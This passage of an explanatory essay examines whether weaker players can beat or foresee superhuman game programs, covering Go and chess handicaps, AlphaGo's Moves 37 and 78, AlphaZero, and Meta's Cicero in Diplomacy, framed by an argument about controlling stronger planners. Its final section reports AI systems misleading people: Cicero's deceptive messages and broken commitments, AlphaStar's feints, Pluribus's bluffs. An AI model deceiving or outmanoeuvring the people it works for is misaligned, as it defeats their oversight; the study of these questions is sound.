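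The rook games allow a comparison over a wider range of time limits. The Leela Chess Zero project converts each score into a performance rating, the rating that would explain the result against those opponents. Leela performed at 2909 against top grandmasters in blitz and at 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, a difference of almost 600 points. Some of that difference probably comes from the weaker field in Jerusalem, because Leela often accepts an early draw by repetition when it is behind, which lowers its score against weak players who are happy to draw. Against only the titled players in Jerusalem, it performed at 2417, which narrows the difference to about 490 points.

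Weaker players seem to gain less from extra time. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler tallied a month of games that Leela played without its queenside knight, against opponents with an average rating of 2389. Leela scored 92% in bullet (the fastest games), 92% in blitz and 93% in rapid (the slowest). This is weak evidence, because the rapid figure covers only 61 games and different people may have chosen different speeds. But it is what we would expect if extra time helps only players who know what to look for.

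### Simplifying as a defence

In Jerusalem, humans won five of the 31 rook games by exchanging pieces until they reached endgames they knew how to win. Each exchange removes possibilities that the stronger player could use. Shin's joseki and his small sacrifice in game 3 had the same purpose. The weaker player still has to be very accurate. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90–92%. Simple positions make accurate moves easier to find, so simplifying may partly explain the high figures.

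*KataGo new run*, a post on a Go forum, describes an experiment in which KataGo discovered the same tactics by itself. In some of its training games, one copy of the network had many more visits per move than the other. The copy with more visits learned to complicate the game, and the one with fewer learned to limit the complications. The post reports that the resulting version stopped invading all four corners at the start of handicap games, perhaps because those moves settle the position too quickly for a player who needs to catch up.

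Leela's programmers tuned special networks on games at knight odds, so the networks choose moves that score well against human opponents, even if a perfect opponent could refute them. An ordinary chess program that is behind will give up a rook to prevent a checkmate that a human might not notice. Sadler explains that for a player giving odds, keeping the position tense matters much more than playing the best moves, and Leela often sacrifices further pawns to do so. Shin said that in Seoul, by contrast, KataGo did not take desperate risks when it was behind, and a version trained specifically to give handicaps might have been harder for him to beat.

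Simplifying can help a player keep a lead but not gain one. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, Shin said that playing safe would hardly work in an even game against AI and he would have to return to his usual aggressive style.

A large enough head start therefore beats a stronger player, even one that nobody can beat on equal terms. The head start needed differs from game to game, and it depends on the time available and on how easily the weaker side can simplify. Such estimates apply only to ordinary play, since one player has used a cyclic attack to beat KataGo while giving the program a nine-stone head start. The harder problem for people who hope to rely on a head start is knowing in advance how large it must be. Professionals had studied Go with AI for ten years before Shin's match, yet guesses about the handicap he would need still ranged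 from two stones to six.

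## Testing whether a stronger player's moves can be foreseen

According to Premise 2 of the argument about control, a better planner wins by moves its opponents do not foresee. KataGo's second move in its first game against Shin Jin-seo was a surprise. But a surprising move does not always win the game, and people who fail to predict a move may still predict other things correctly. Two moves from the March 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one by each player, help to separate whether a move was foreseen from whether it won the game and what else people could predict.

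### Move 37 of game 2

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Lee had a few stones near the top and bottom of the right side, and with move 36 he placed another between them, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo answered with a *shoulder hit*. This is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press the enemy stone towards the edge.

Shoulder hits are common, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, says that Go players learn from a young age to use the move only on the third or fourth line. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that surprised researchers. The usual objection to a fifth-line shoulder hit is that it gives the opponent too much territory along the side in return for the attacker's influence over the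 centre.

Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that players suspected the operator placing AlphaGo's stones of making an error. One commentator double-checked his screens for a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture. In DeepMind's London office, researcher Lucas Baker was explaining the game to his colleagues. He knew both Go and AlphaGo's design well, but he stopped talking when he saw the move. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room and had helped build AlphaGo, says they spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be.

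Lee thought for about 15 minutes before replying, an eighth of the two hours he had for the game. He resigned after 211 moves, and American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes him saying he never felt he was leading.

Move 37's effect on the result is less clear. Silver says it formed a pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. The professional An Younggil, however, admired Lee's reply and thought control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a log of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, reports that Yoo Changhyuk, one of the Korean commentators, blamed mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he had used up his two hours and had only a minute for each move. If Yoo is right, Move 37 may have helped AlphaGo partly by taking up a quarter of an hour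 of Lee's time. A strong program could estimate how much better the move was than the alternatives, but nobody can find out how Lee would have played without it.

### What the "one in ten thousand" figure measures

Google announced after the match that, based on AlphaGo's data, Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". Google DeepMind's current page about AlphaGo gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", without mentioning a human. A reader could easily conclude that AlphaGo itself was very unlikely to play the move and got lucky.

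AlphaGo's search used a policy network that imitates human players, and this network gave Move 37 a probability of about 0.0001. That figure is an estimate of how likely a person would be to play the move. The chance that AlphaGo would choose it after searching is separate and could have been close to 100%.

With 325 empty points on the board, a player choosing at random would have been about 30 times as likely to play Move 37 as a human player was by the network's estimate. The network had learned that people avoid such moves. But many of the other legal moves may have had equally low probabilities. If 300 of them had a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, people would play one of them 3% of the time, far more often than they would play any particular one.

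The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the network, which learned from games on an online server and so describes that server's players better than it describes Lee.

### How search can choose a move that people avoid

In tree search, a low probability from the policy network delays the first visit to a move but has very little effect after that.

We can see how long the delay lasts by using the same settings as in the earlier example of tree search, where *c* is 1 and unvisited moves have an average value of 0. Suppose that the best conventional move, A, has an average value of +0.05, and that an unconventional move, X, has a probability of 0.0001. After *N* visits to the position, X has a score of 0.0001 × √*N*. The search first tries X when this score exceeds A's, which happens when

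$$0.0001\sqrt{N} > 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad N > 250{,}000$$

The calculation leaves out A's own bonus, which is tiny by then. AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions per second, so it would reach X after about four seconds. If that visit returns a value of +0.2, X's score rises well above A's, and the program keeps visiting X as long as X's average stays higher than A's. After about four more seconds, X has more visits than A, and the program plays X.

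For this to happen with Move 37, some part of AlphaGo had to give the move a high value. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, uses the published design to try to work out which part. AlphaGo averaged two estimates of each position, one from the value network and one from fast simulated games in which a simpler network trained on human play chose the moves. Bailey reasons that the high value must have come from the value network, because that network had learned from self-play.

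Bailey also concludes that the move was not inevitable. If Silver and colleagues had trained AlphaGo a second time, its self-play games might never have included positions of this kind, so the new version might not have learned that such a move could be good. Even the original version might have run out of time before trying it. Bailey bases both conclusions on AlphaGo's design, without records of what it calculated during the game.

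### Move 78 of game 4

Lee had already lost the match when he played game 4 on 13 March. He had White, and AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. On move 78, Lee wedged a stone between two Black stones in the centre, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake on move 79. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo was therefore using a badly wrong evaluation to choose its replies for several moves. It then played a series of moves that commentators found plainly bad, and resigned after Lee's move 180.

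Google gave Move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance as Move 37. The search rule may explain how AlphaGo could find Move 37 but miss Move 78. AlphaGo could choose Move 37 from the position on the board, which receives every visit. To prepare for Move 78, it had to consider the move as a possible reply several steps down the tree, in a position that might receive only a twentieth of the visits. With a million visits, that position would get 50,000, but in the example above, a move with a probability of 0.0001 needed 250,000 before the program tried it once. This may be why AlphaGo was unprepared, although it does not explain why the program replied so badly after Move 78 was played.

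The American commentator Michael Redmond, who holds the highest professional rank, called Move 78 brilliant on the day. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that after reviewing the game, he became convinced that the move "didn't actually work". If he is right, a correct reply would have refuted it, and Lee won because AlphaGo didn't find that reply.

Lee's win is evidence against a simple link between surprise and strength. The policy network gave Lee's move as low a probability as AlphaGo's, although AlphaGo was probably the stronger player. A weaker player can also surprise a stronger one, and the surprise may win the game even if the move is unsound.

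### Predicting a move, a plan or a result

An observer can try to predict a player's next move, the plan behind it or the final result. Baker and his colleagues failed to predict the move in game 2 and struggled for an hour or more to work out the plan behind it. Someone who knew nothing about Go but had seen AlphaGo win game 1 might still have predicted that it would win game 2.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about Stockfish relies on this difference between moves and results. *Vingean uncertainty* traces the idea to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face the same problem whenever they imagine a mind greater than their own.

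If you could always predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. You cannot play that well, so you cannot always predict its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to programmers, who give up the ability to predict a program's exact moves when they make it better than themselves at chess. As the program improves, they become more confident that it will win, even though they are less sure of its next move.

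This proof is sound, but it rules out only predicting every move exactly, and only for people without a machine's help, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it to see what it would play. Partial prediction is possible and can be quite good. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which studied professional Go games from 1950 onward, found that about 40% of the professionals' moves matched the choice of a superhuman program. Someone who guessed that the program would play the professional's move in those positions would therefore have been right about two times in five.

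Predicting most of a program's moves may not help much over a whole game. A person who predicted each move with 90% accuracy would get 100 in a row right only about once in 38,000 attempts. The moves they missed might also be the ones that decided the game.

Predicting the result requires more than the proof provides. The observer also has to know which player is stronger. Before the 2016 match, Lee expected to win in a landslide, and Google wrote afterwards that AlphaGo's four wins came "to everyone's surprise, including ours". Most observers predicted wrongly because they had little evidence of how much AlphaGo had improved since it beat Fan Hui. After three games they had better evidence, but AlphaGo lost the fourth. Confident predictions became reasonable only with a long record, such as Master's 60 straight wins.

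The observer also has to know what the player is trying to achieve. *Vingean uncertainty* notes that Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win. In a game, the rules define winning, and the programmers write or train the program to pursue it. When nobody has specified the goal so clearly, people have to infer it from behaviour, so they must understand some of that behaviour before they can predict its outcome.

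Even in Go, a small misunderstanding of a player's goal can matter. AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, so it would give up points to make a win safer. Late in game 2, its move 167 looked like a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back. An Younggil suggested that commentators should read such slack moves as declarations of victory. An observer who assumed that AlphaGo wanted as many points as possible would have misread both the move and the state of the game.

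Observers cannot always assume that a strong program's strange moves are good. In game 5, AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake, though Hassabis wrote in his log that it could have been a creative new move. Redmond thought it was similar to the mistake in game 4. AlphaGo won the game, but that does not show whether the move was a mistake.

### Surprising strategies in poker and Diplomacy

Dharna and colleagues also describe the poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017. Players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and all of it, or $25 to $100 when the pot is $100. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot that size. An opponent holding the second-best possible hand could spend five minutes deciding whether the program had the best one or was bluffing. Strong players had long ignored these *overbets* because they associated them with bad players who bet everything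 for no reason.

After each day's play, the researchers gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held, but the professionals still lost. Poker players normally see an opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands, according to Noam Brown, who led the research.

Knowing more about a poker strategy does not necessarily make the next bet predictable. A good strategy makes the same large bet with very strong hands and some weak ones, in proportions that make calling and folding about equally attractive to the opponent. A professional who knew those proportions exactly might still not know which kind of hand was behind a particular bet. Moves can therefore be unpredictable because of deliberate randomness as well as superior planning.

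Diplomacy adds the difficulty of predicting how several opponents will react. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the game in which players cannot talk to each other. When playing Germany, traditionally a land power, it often built mostly fleets early in the game. This left its western border weak, so its success depended on France not attacking. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, says most French players could have attacked but did not, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. In another game, playing England, Diplodocus gave up its whole homeland, so it could not build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in an extremely strong position.

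Zijlstra has copied some of these ideas. When he is under attack, he now pushes for areas that are easy to defend instead of protecting his home territory first. He suspects that the full German opening would improve his average result, but he doesn't use it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. Other people may likewise fail to predict a strategy they could easily have thought of, because they would not accept the risk.

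Dharna and colleagues chose their stories because the behaviour was unexpected. The collection is good evidence that programs can surprise experts in very different games, but we cannot use it to estimate how often they do or how many of their wins depend on surprise.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People who fail to foresee a program's moves might still learn the ideas behind them afterwards. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700.

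The researchers first searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that corresponded to plans several moves long. They kept a pattern only if another AI program could learn it from examples and if it contained something missing from human games. They then found positions that illustrated each remaining pattern and used them as puzzles, counting AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.

In the first phase, the grandmasters solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its main calculations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each phase had 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, so the published percentages correspond to the numbers below.

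| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The correct answer was whatever AlphaZero played, so the scores measure how well people could predict a superhuman program. Some of the best players in the world predicted a quarter of its moves in positions chosen to be unfamiliar, and almost half after a short lesson.

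In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke an advance by one of Black's pawns, then withdrew the bishop to a square it could have reached in one move. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to that square. The detour leaves the Black king more exposed, though it seems to waste time. In one line of AlphaZero's calculations, White later gives up the queen and gets the better position only because the pawn has moved. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the detour clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this idea in the first phase, but solved two of four new ones in the third.

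Another grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space while a pawn behind, but rejected its move in a puzzle on the same idea after the lesson. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues speculate that these players had learned the idea but still trusted more familiar strategies.

The sample is very small, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. Some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles in the third phase, or from the players realising that the expected answer was usually an odd-looking move.

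### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

Shin and colleagues studied far more players but did not run an experiment. They analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used KataGo to compare the chance of winning after the human's choice with the chance after the program's own choice. A smaller difference gave the move a higher quality score.

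The study measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any previous game in the data. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game.

The quality of professional Go play changed relatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory. It rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top players and other superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before this period, the novel move in a game averaged about 0.61 points lower in quality than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which reduced the difference to about 0.09.

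Professionals probably learned ideas from the programs that they could apply to new positions, rather than only memorising moves. When Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by then, and so did the quality of replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's choices. Memorised sequences would not help much in these situations.

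The timing makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement, since it is hard to think of anything else that could have changed professional Go so suddenly. But the measure of move quality is weakened by its reliance on KataGo's evaluations, because players who had studied similar programs may have learned to favor the same moves as KataGo, including any that are wrong.

Chess may have changed less than Go. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people still play with much the same strength and style, and that the main lesson from AlphaZero was arguably to push the pawn on the king's side edge of the board a little more often. The essay offers no measurements comparable to those for Go. Chess players had also been learning from strong programs for years before AlphaZero, so there may have been less left to discover.

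### Understanding a move after the game is over

People took different amounts of time to understand AlphaGo's play. Lee had 15 minutes at the board, and the London office spent an hour or two on the plan. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reports that Fan Hui and two top Chinese professionals published a detailed analysis of the games in September, six months after the match. Silver says the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

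A player who understands a stronger opponent's moves too late to win one game can still use that understanding in the next. After game 4, the Korean commentator Song Taegon thought that Lee had learned to read AlphaGo better. Shin Jin-seo likewise changed his approach after losing his first game to KataGo. Both players could lose a game and play again, and their opponents did not change between games.

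In a contest that happens only once, a player can use only what people have learned beforehand, perhaps from earlier programs or from a copy of the opponent, if one is available. The grandmasters' results suggest that such lessons carry over to new positions, but even after studying AlphaZero's calculations, they failed to predict its move in 28 of the 52 new puzzles.

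## Finding out what a win came from

A program can win because it plans better than its opponents, but also because it moves faster, starts from a better position, or faces people who don't know what they are playing against. The score alone doesn't show which of these causes mattered, so researchers remove one part of the program, or change one condition, and play the games again. This test is called an *ablation*. Ataraxos's developers ran one by switching off its search.

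Diplomacy suits this kind of test because its players both talk and move units, so researchers can remove the talking and see what changes. After Meta's program Cicero did well against people in 2022, many readers concluded that it had won through what it said to other players. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) cites a Washington Post article that called Cicero "adept at negotiation and trickery", and checks such claims.

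### The rules of Diplomacy

The seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe that starts in 1901. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are *supply centres*. The number of centres a player holds determines how many armies and fleets they can keep. A player with 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

Every spring and autumn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. One unit attacking one defender usually fails, because equal forces block each other. If a second unit supports the attack, the defender is outnumbered and has to retreat. The supporting unit may belong to another player, so two allies can take regions that neither could take alone.

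No agreement is binding. An ally who promised support can send the unit somewhere else, and the other player finds out only when everyone's orders take effect.

Most games of Diplomacy end without an outright winner. In the league that Cicero joined, play stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. If the players finish with 10, 9, 6, 5, 4, 0 and 0 centres, the leader has 29% of the centres but receives 39% of the score. Seven equally skilled players would average 14.3% each.

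### Why self-play was not enough

Games with allies can have several equilibria whose strategies can fail when combined, unlike those of two-player zero-sum games. For example, driving works if everyone keeps to the same side of the road, left or right, but a driver that has practised only with copies of itself may have learned the wrong side for the country it visits.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe this problem and how they designed Cicero to avoid it. They had earlier used self-play to train a program for Diplomacy without messages. It was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly with several human players, because its moves did not fit what potential allies expected. Other researchers' negotiating programs, also trained by self-play, completed their tasks in a language that people could not interpret.

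Imitating people has a different weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an imitation program that, playing England, has a 94% chance of shipping an army to Norway, a sensible move. When Russia thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead, the program has an 85% chance of going to Belgium, even though England never agreed to this. In human games, players send such thanks after a real agreement, so the program had learned to associate the thanks with the move. Anyone who noticed this could steer the program by thanking it for an agreement it never made.

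### Planning that stays close to human play

Cicero combines imitation with planning. It starts with a model trained on human games, which estimates the probability that a person would give each set of orders, taking into account both the board and the messages. It then assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people do. In symbols, player *i* chooses probabilities π<sub>i</sub> for the possible orders to maximise

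$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\Vert\, \tau_i)$$

Here *u* is the player's expected score, which also depends on the other players' choices π<sub>−i</sub>. The human model's probabilities are τ, *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the player's probabilities differ from them, and λ sets the penalty for this difference. If the other players' choices are fixed, the best probability for a set of orders *a* is proportional to τ(*a*) × e<sup>*u*(*a*)/λ</sup>.

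Suppose the human model gives a familiar set of orders a 90% chance and an unusual set 10%, but the unusual set would raise the player's expected score by 5 percentage points. Cicero predicts that the player will choose the unusual orders 12% of the time with λ at 0.3, and 94% of the time with λ at 0.01. How closely a particular opponent follows human habits is unknown, so Cicero averages over a range of λ values, which runs from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments for the position.

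Cicero uses a λ of only 0.003 for its own orders. In this example, it would choose the unusual orders if they gained more than about 0.7 percentage points. Human habits therefore affect its predictions of other players much more than its own final choice.

The expected scores come from a value network that Bakhtin and colleagues trained by self-play, with a similar penalty to keep the play human-like. The self-play games contained no messages, but the network could still learn some effects of negotiation because the human games it started from include joint attacks that players had arranged in private.

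### One turn with Cicero as France

Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, though both would gain by stopping. Cicero proposes that England turn against Russia while France turns against Italy. England agrees to move its fleet out of the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic.

Cicero first narrows the millions of possible orders to 35 plausible sets for each player. It then predicts what the other players will do, one at a time, because each knows only their own conversations. Germany, for instance, should not react to a truce it has not heard about. For England, the agreement changes the human model's probabilities, and Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel.

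Next, Cicero looks for the orders that score best against these predictions. It decides to withdraw its fleet as agreed and begin moving its armies away from the coast. These orders, together with a set of orders for England, form an *intent*, the plan that its next message to England must fit. For England's orders, Cicero considers only those that England is likely to accept and that a person might propose, and picks the set that is best for France.

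A language model then turns the intent into candidate messages. Meta labelled each of 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games with the orders it seemed to imply, then trained the model on them so that it learned which words go with which plans. Two expert players rated messages for 126 situations and judged 93% consistent with the program's plan, compared with 83% from a version that was given the board but no intent.

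The candidates pass through several filters before Cicero sends one. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, such as a reference to the wrong region, and in the league games they rejected 53% of the messages. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent. When the choice of message matters enough, a further filter estimates how England would respond to each of eight candidates and discards the three that would be worst for France. This can stop Cicero from revealing an attack to the player it plans to attack.

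Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message and submits its latest orders at the deadline, so a different reply from England would have led to different orders. If England had refused to trust France, Cicero would have predicted an English attack with about 90% probability, kept its armies on the coast and attacked Edinburgh. If England had demanded that France also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero would have withdrawn only the fleet, because the rest of the deal left it too exposed.

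Messages can affect the result of a game because incoming ones help Cicero predict other players and outgoing ones may change what those players do. Cicero considers these effects only for the current turn's orders, and does not plan how a message might build or damage a relationship over the rest of the game.

### The league result

Meta entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, with five minutes for each round of negotiation, and sent 5,277 messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report that its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%.

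Part of that ratio follows from the scoring. The shares in each game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero gained lowered its opponents' average. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that seven equal players would get, which is still a large advantage over 40 games.

Cicero also finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, ranking fourth of 46 in the published table of scores. It was second of the 19 who played at least five games, behind a person whose average score was 35.1% over 11 games. It came first of 21 participants in an eight-game tournament within the league.

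Bakhtin and colleagues called this human-level play, and the evidence does not support calling it superhuman. Cicero did not play a long series against the world's best players, and one regular participant in the league had a higher average. Many of its opponents played only once. The short negotiations may also have helped Cicero, because people had little time to notice its mistakes or work out detailed plans. Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer formats to be harder.

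Cicero's result may also have come from its anonymity. Meta waited until the research ended to tell players that one participant in each game was a program. In earlier experiments without messages, several people said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. If all six opponents had agreed to attack Cicero, they could probably have eliminated it, however well it planned. In 24 later games, Wongkamjan and colleagues told the human players that programs were taking part, and copies of Cicero still won 20. But the copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

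### Removing the messages

The league games give some direct evidence about what Cicero's conversations achieved. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any talking. They counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. Cicero took part in 2.6 of these coordinated supports per game, compared with 2.1 under its original orders. The human players averaged 3.5.

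Negotiation within the turn therefore added about one coordinated support every two games. This count misses benefits such as attacks that neighbours called off, or goodwill from earlier turns. It also doesn't measure how many points the extra supports were worth.

To measure the effect on the score, Bakhtin and colleagues simulated games in which one program played against six copies of another. The six copies were either Cicero itself or an imitation program that copied the orders and messages of highly rated people without planning. Each score below comes from 280 games, except where a program faces six copies of itself and so must average 14.3%.

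| Program in the single seat | Score against six imitation programs | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero, with a value network trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation program | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Messages seem to help Cicero a great deal against the imitation programs. Removing them cut its score by two thirds, and sending more raised the score to 50.4%. But the content of the messages hardly mattered. When Bakhtin and colleagues removed the intents and the filters, so that the messages no longer had to fit any plan, the score rose slightly to 35.5%, because more messages got through. Friendly players exchange many messages in human games, so the imitation programs had learned to treat anyone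 who wrote to them often as a friend.

The copies of Cicero were much harder to influence, since they use planning to reject orders that would hurt them. Sending more messages made no clear difference against them. A version of Cicero that planned but neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5%, more than twice the score of the imitation program, which talked but did not plan. Planning therefore helped more than talking against these opponents, although going without messages still lowered Cicero's score by about a quarter.

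### The 180-game test

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages mattered. They ran 180 games with a copy of Cicero playing each of the seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The researchers assigned the powers at random and stopped each game after 14 movement turns, each with ten minutes for messages.

The three speakers in a game all had the same level of communication, and each level had 60 games:

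- Full language, with Cicero's ordinary messages.
- Game actions only, in which a message got through only if a parser could translate it into orders or other actions in the game.
- Random messages from an archive of human games, which matched the sender, the recipient and the year but had nothing to do with the position.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then estimated how many supply centres each power and each level of communication was worth. Playing France was worth 2.8 more centres than playing Russia, the median power (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best level of communication, which was limited to game actions, was worth only 0.2 centres more than random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). Neither that level nor full language differed significantly from random messages.

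The researchers say that playing France had 14 times the effect of the best communication, but that ratio is very uncertain. If messages were worth 0.9 centres, the top of the interval, playing France would have only about three times their effect. A gain of 0.9 centres would also be useful, since seven equal players would hold 4.9 each.

The comparison with random messages doesn't show how much a speaker would lose by staying silent. Random messages could help their sender by sounding friendly, or hurt the recipient by suggesting plans that nobody intends to carry out. Meta also compared Cicero with a silent version in simulations and found a larger difference. But the silent version also ignored incoming messages, so it may have done worse partly because it lacked information.

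The test is also limited by having three speakers at the same level. If one speaker talks another into a bad move, the first gains centres and the second loses them, so the speakers' average may not change. The test can detect speakers who cooperate to take centres from the silent players, but it could miss a speaker who is very good at exploiting the other two.

The most important limit on what the 180 games show about people is that Cicero's opponents were copies of itself. The copies share the same model of how everyone will play, so one copy probably learns little from another's message that it could not predict from the board. People are less predictable, and their messages may be more informative. People may also be easier to persuade than Cicero, or more likely to hold a grudge. The games are therefore good evidence that Cicero did not need meaningful conversation to do well against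 itself, but weak evidence about how much conversation helped it against people in the league.

Every copy planned in the same way, so their results also do not measure tactical skill. France's advantage came from its position on the map. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that tactics drive Cicero's performance. The best support for this comes from Meta's simulations, in which agents that planned but did not talk beat agents that talked but did not plan.

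A more direct test would compare how well Cicero plays against people with and without its full use of language. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 games in which people would face a version of Cicero that could only send messages about moves. With so few games, they could detect only a large drop in its win rate.

### When negotiation hides an advantage

Removing negotiation can also make a difference in skill easier to see. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models with no special training for the game. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model. The score combined how long a player survived, how many centres it held and how early it won.

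OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by 0.65 points in games with negotiation and by 3.1 points in games without it. The smaller lead could easily be chance (p = 0.79), while the larger one is less likely to be (p = 0.021). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. But they do not report a test of whether the lead changed between the two conditions, so their explanation, though plausible, needs testing in more games.

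The value of a skill therefore depends on the opponents and on the program's other skills. Messages gained Cicero 21 percentage points against imitation programs and about 4 against copies of itself, and nobody has measured their effect against people. Its league result is good evidence that a program can plan well among human players and keep their cooperation, but it does not show that Cicero won by negotiating better than they did.

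People may attribute a win to negotiation when it came mostly from tactics, or to planning when it came from something simpler, such as speed. Researchers could test how much of the Generals.io program's success came from planning rather than speed by limiting it to human reaction times and having it play the same people again.

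## Judging whether a program deceives

Cicero may have won few of its games by talking, but some of its messages misled other players. Meta had said it trained the program to be largely honest. Researchers who later read the game records called Cicero "an expert liar", while others who ran new games with it concluded that it deceives less than people do. The two groups counted different things as deception.

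### What counts as deception

A *lie* is a statement that the speaker knows is false and makes in order to mislead. Applying this definition requires finding out what the speaker knew. People can say what they knew if they are willing, but a program's report would be no more reliable than its other messages.

A *broken commitment*, where a player says they will do something and then doesn't do it, is easier to observe because it only requires comparing words with actions. This definition also covers players who changed their minds or entered the wrong order. It doesn't cover a player who falsely tells Italy that Turkey is planning an attack, because this isn't a promise.

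*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader definition, the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A program can meet it without having beliefs or goals of its own, as long as its behaviour regularly leads people to believe false things and this pattern makes sense given what its training rewarded. The definition covers actions as well as words. For example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, sends troops towards places it isn't going to attack, and the poker program Pluribus bluffs.

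Bluffing is a hard case for this definition because an opponent who knows how often a program bluffs with a given bet has no false belief about the odds, even if they guess wrong in a particular hand.

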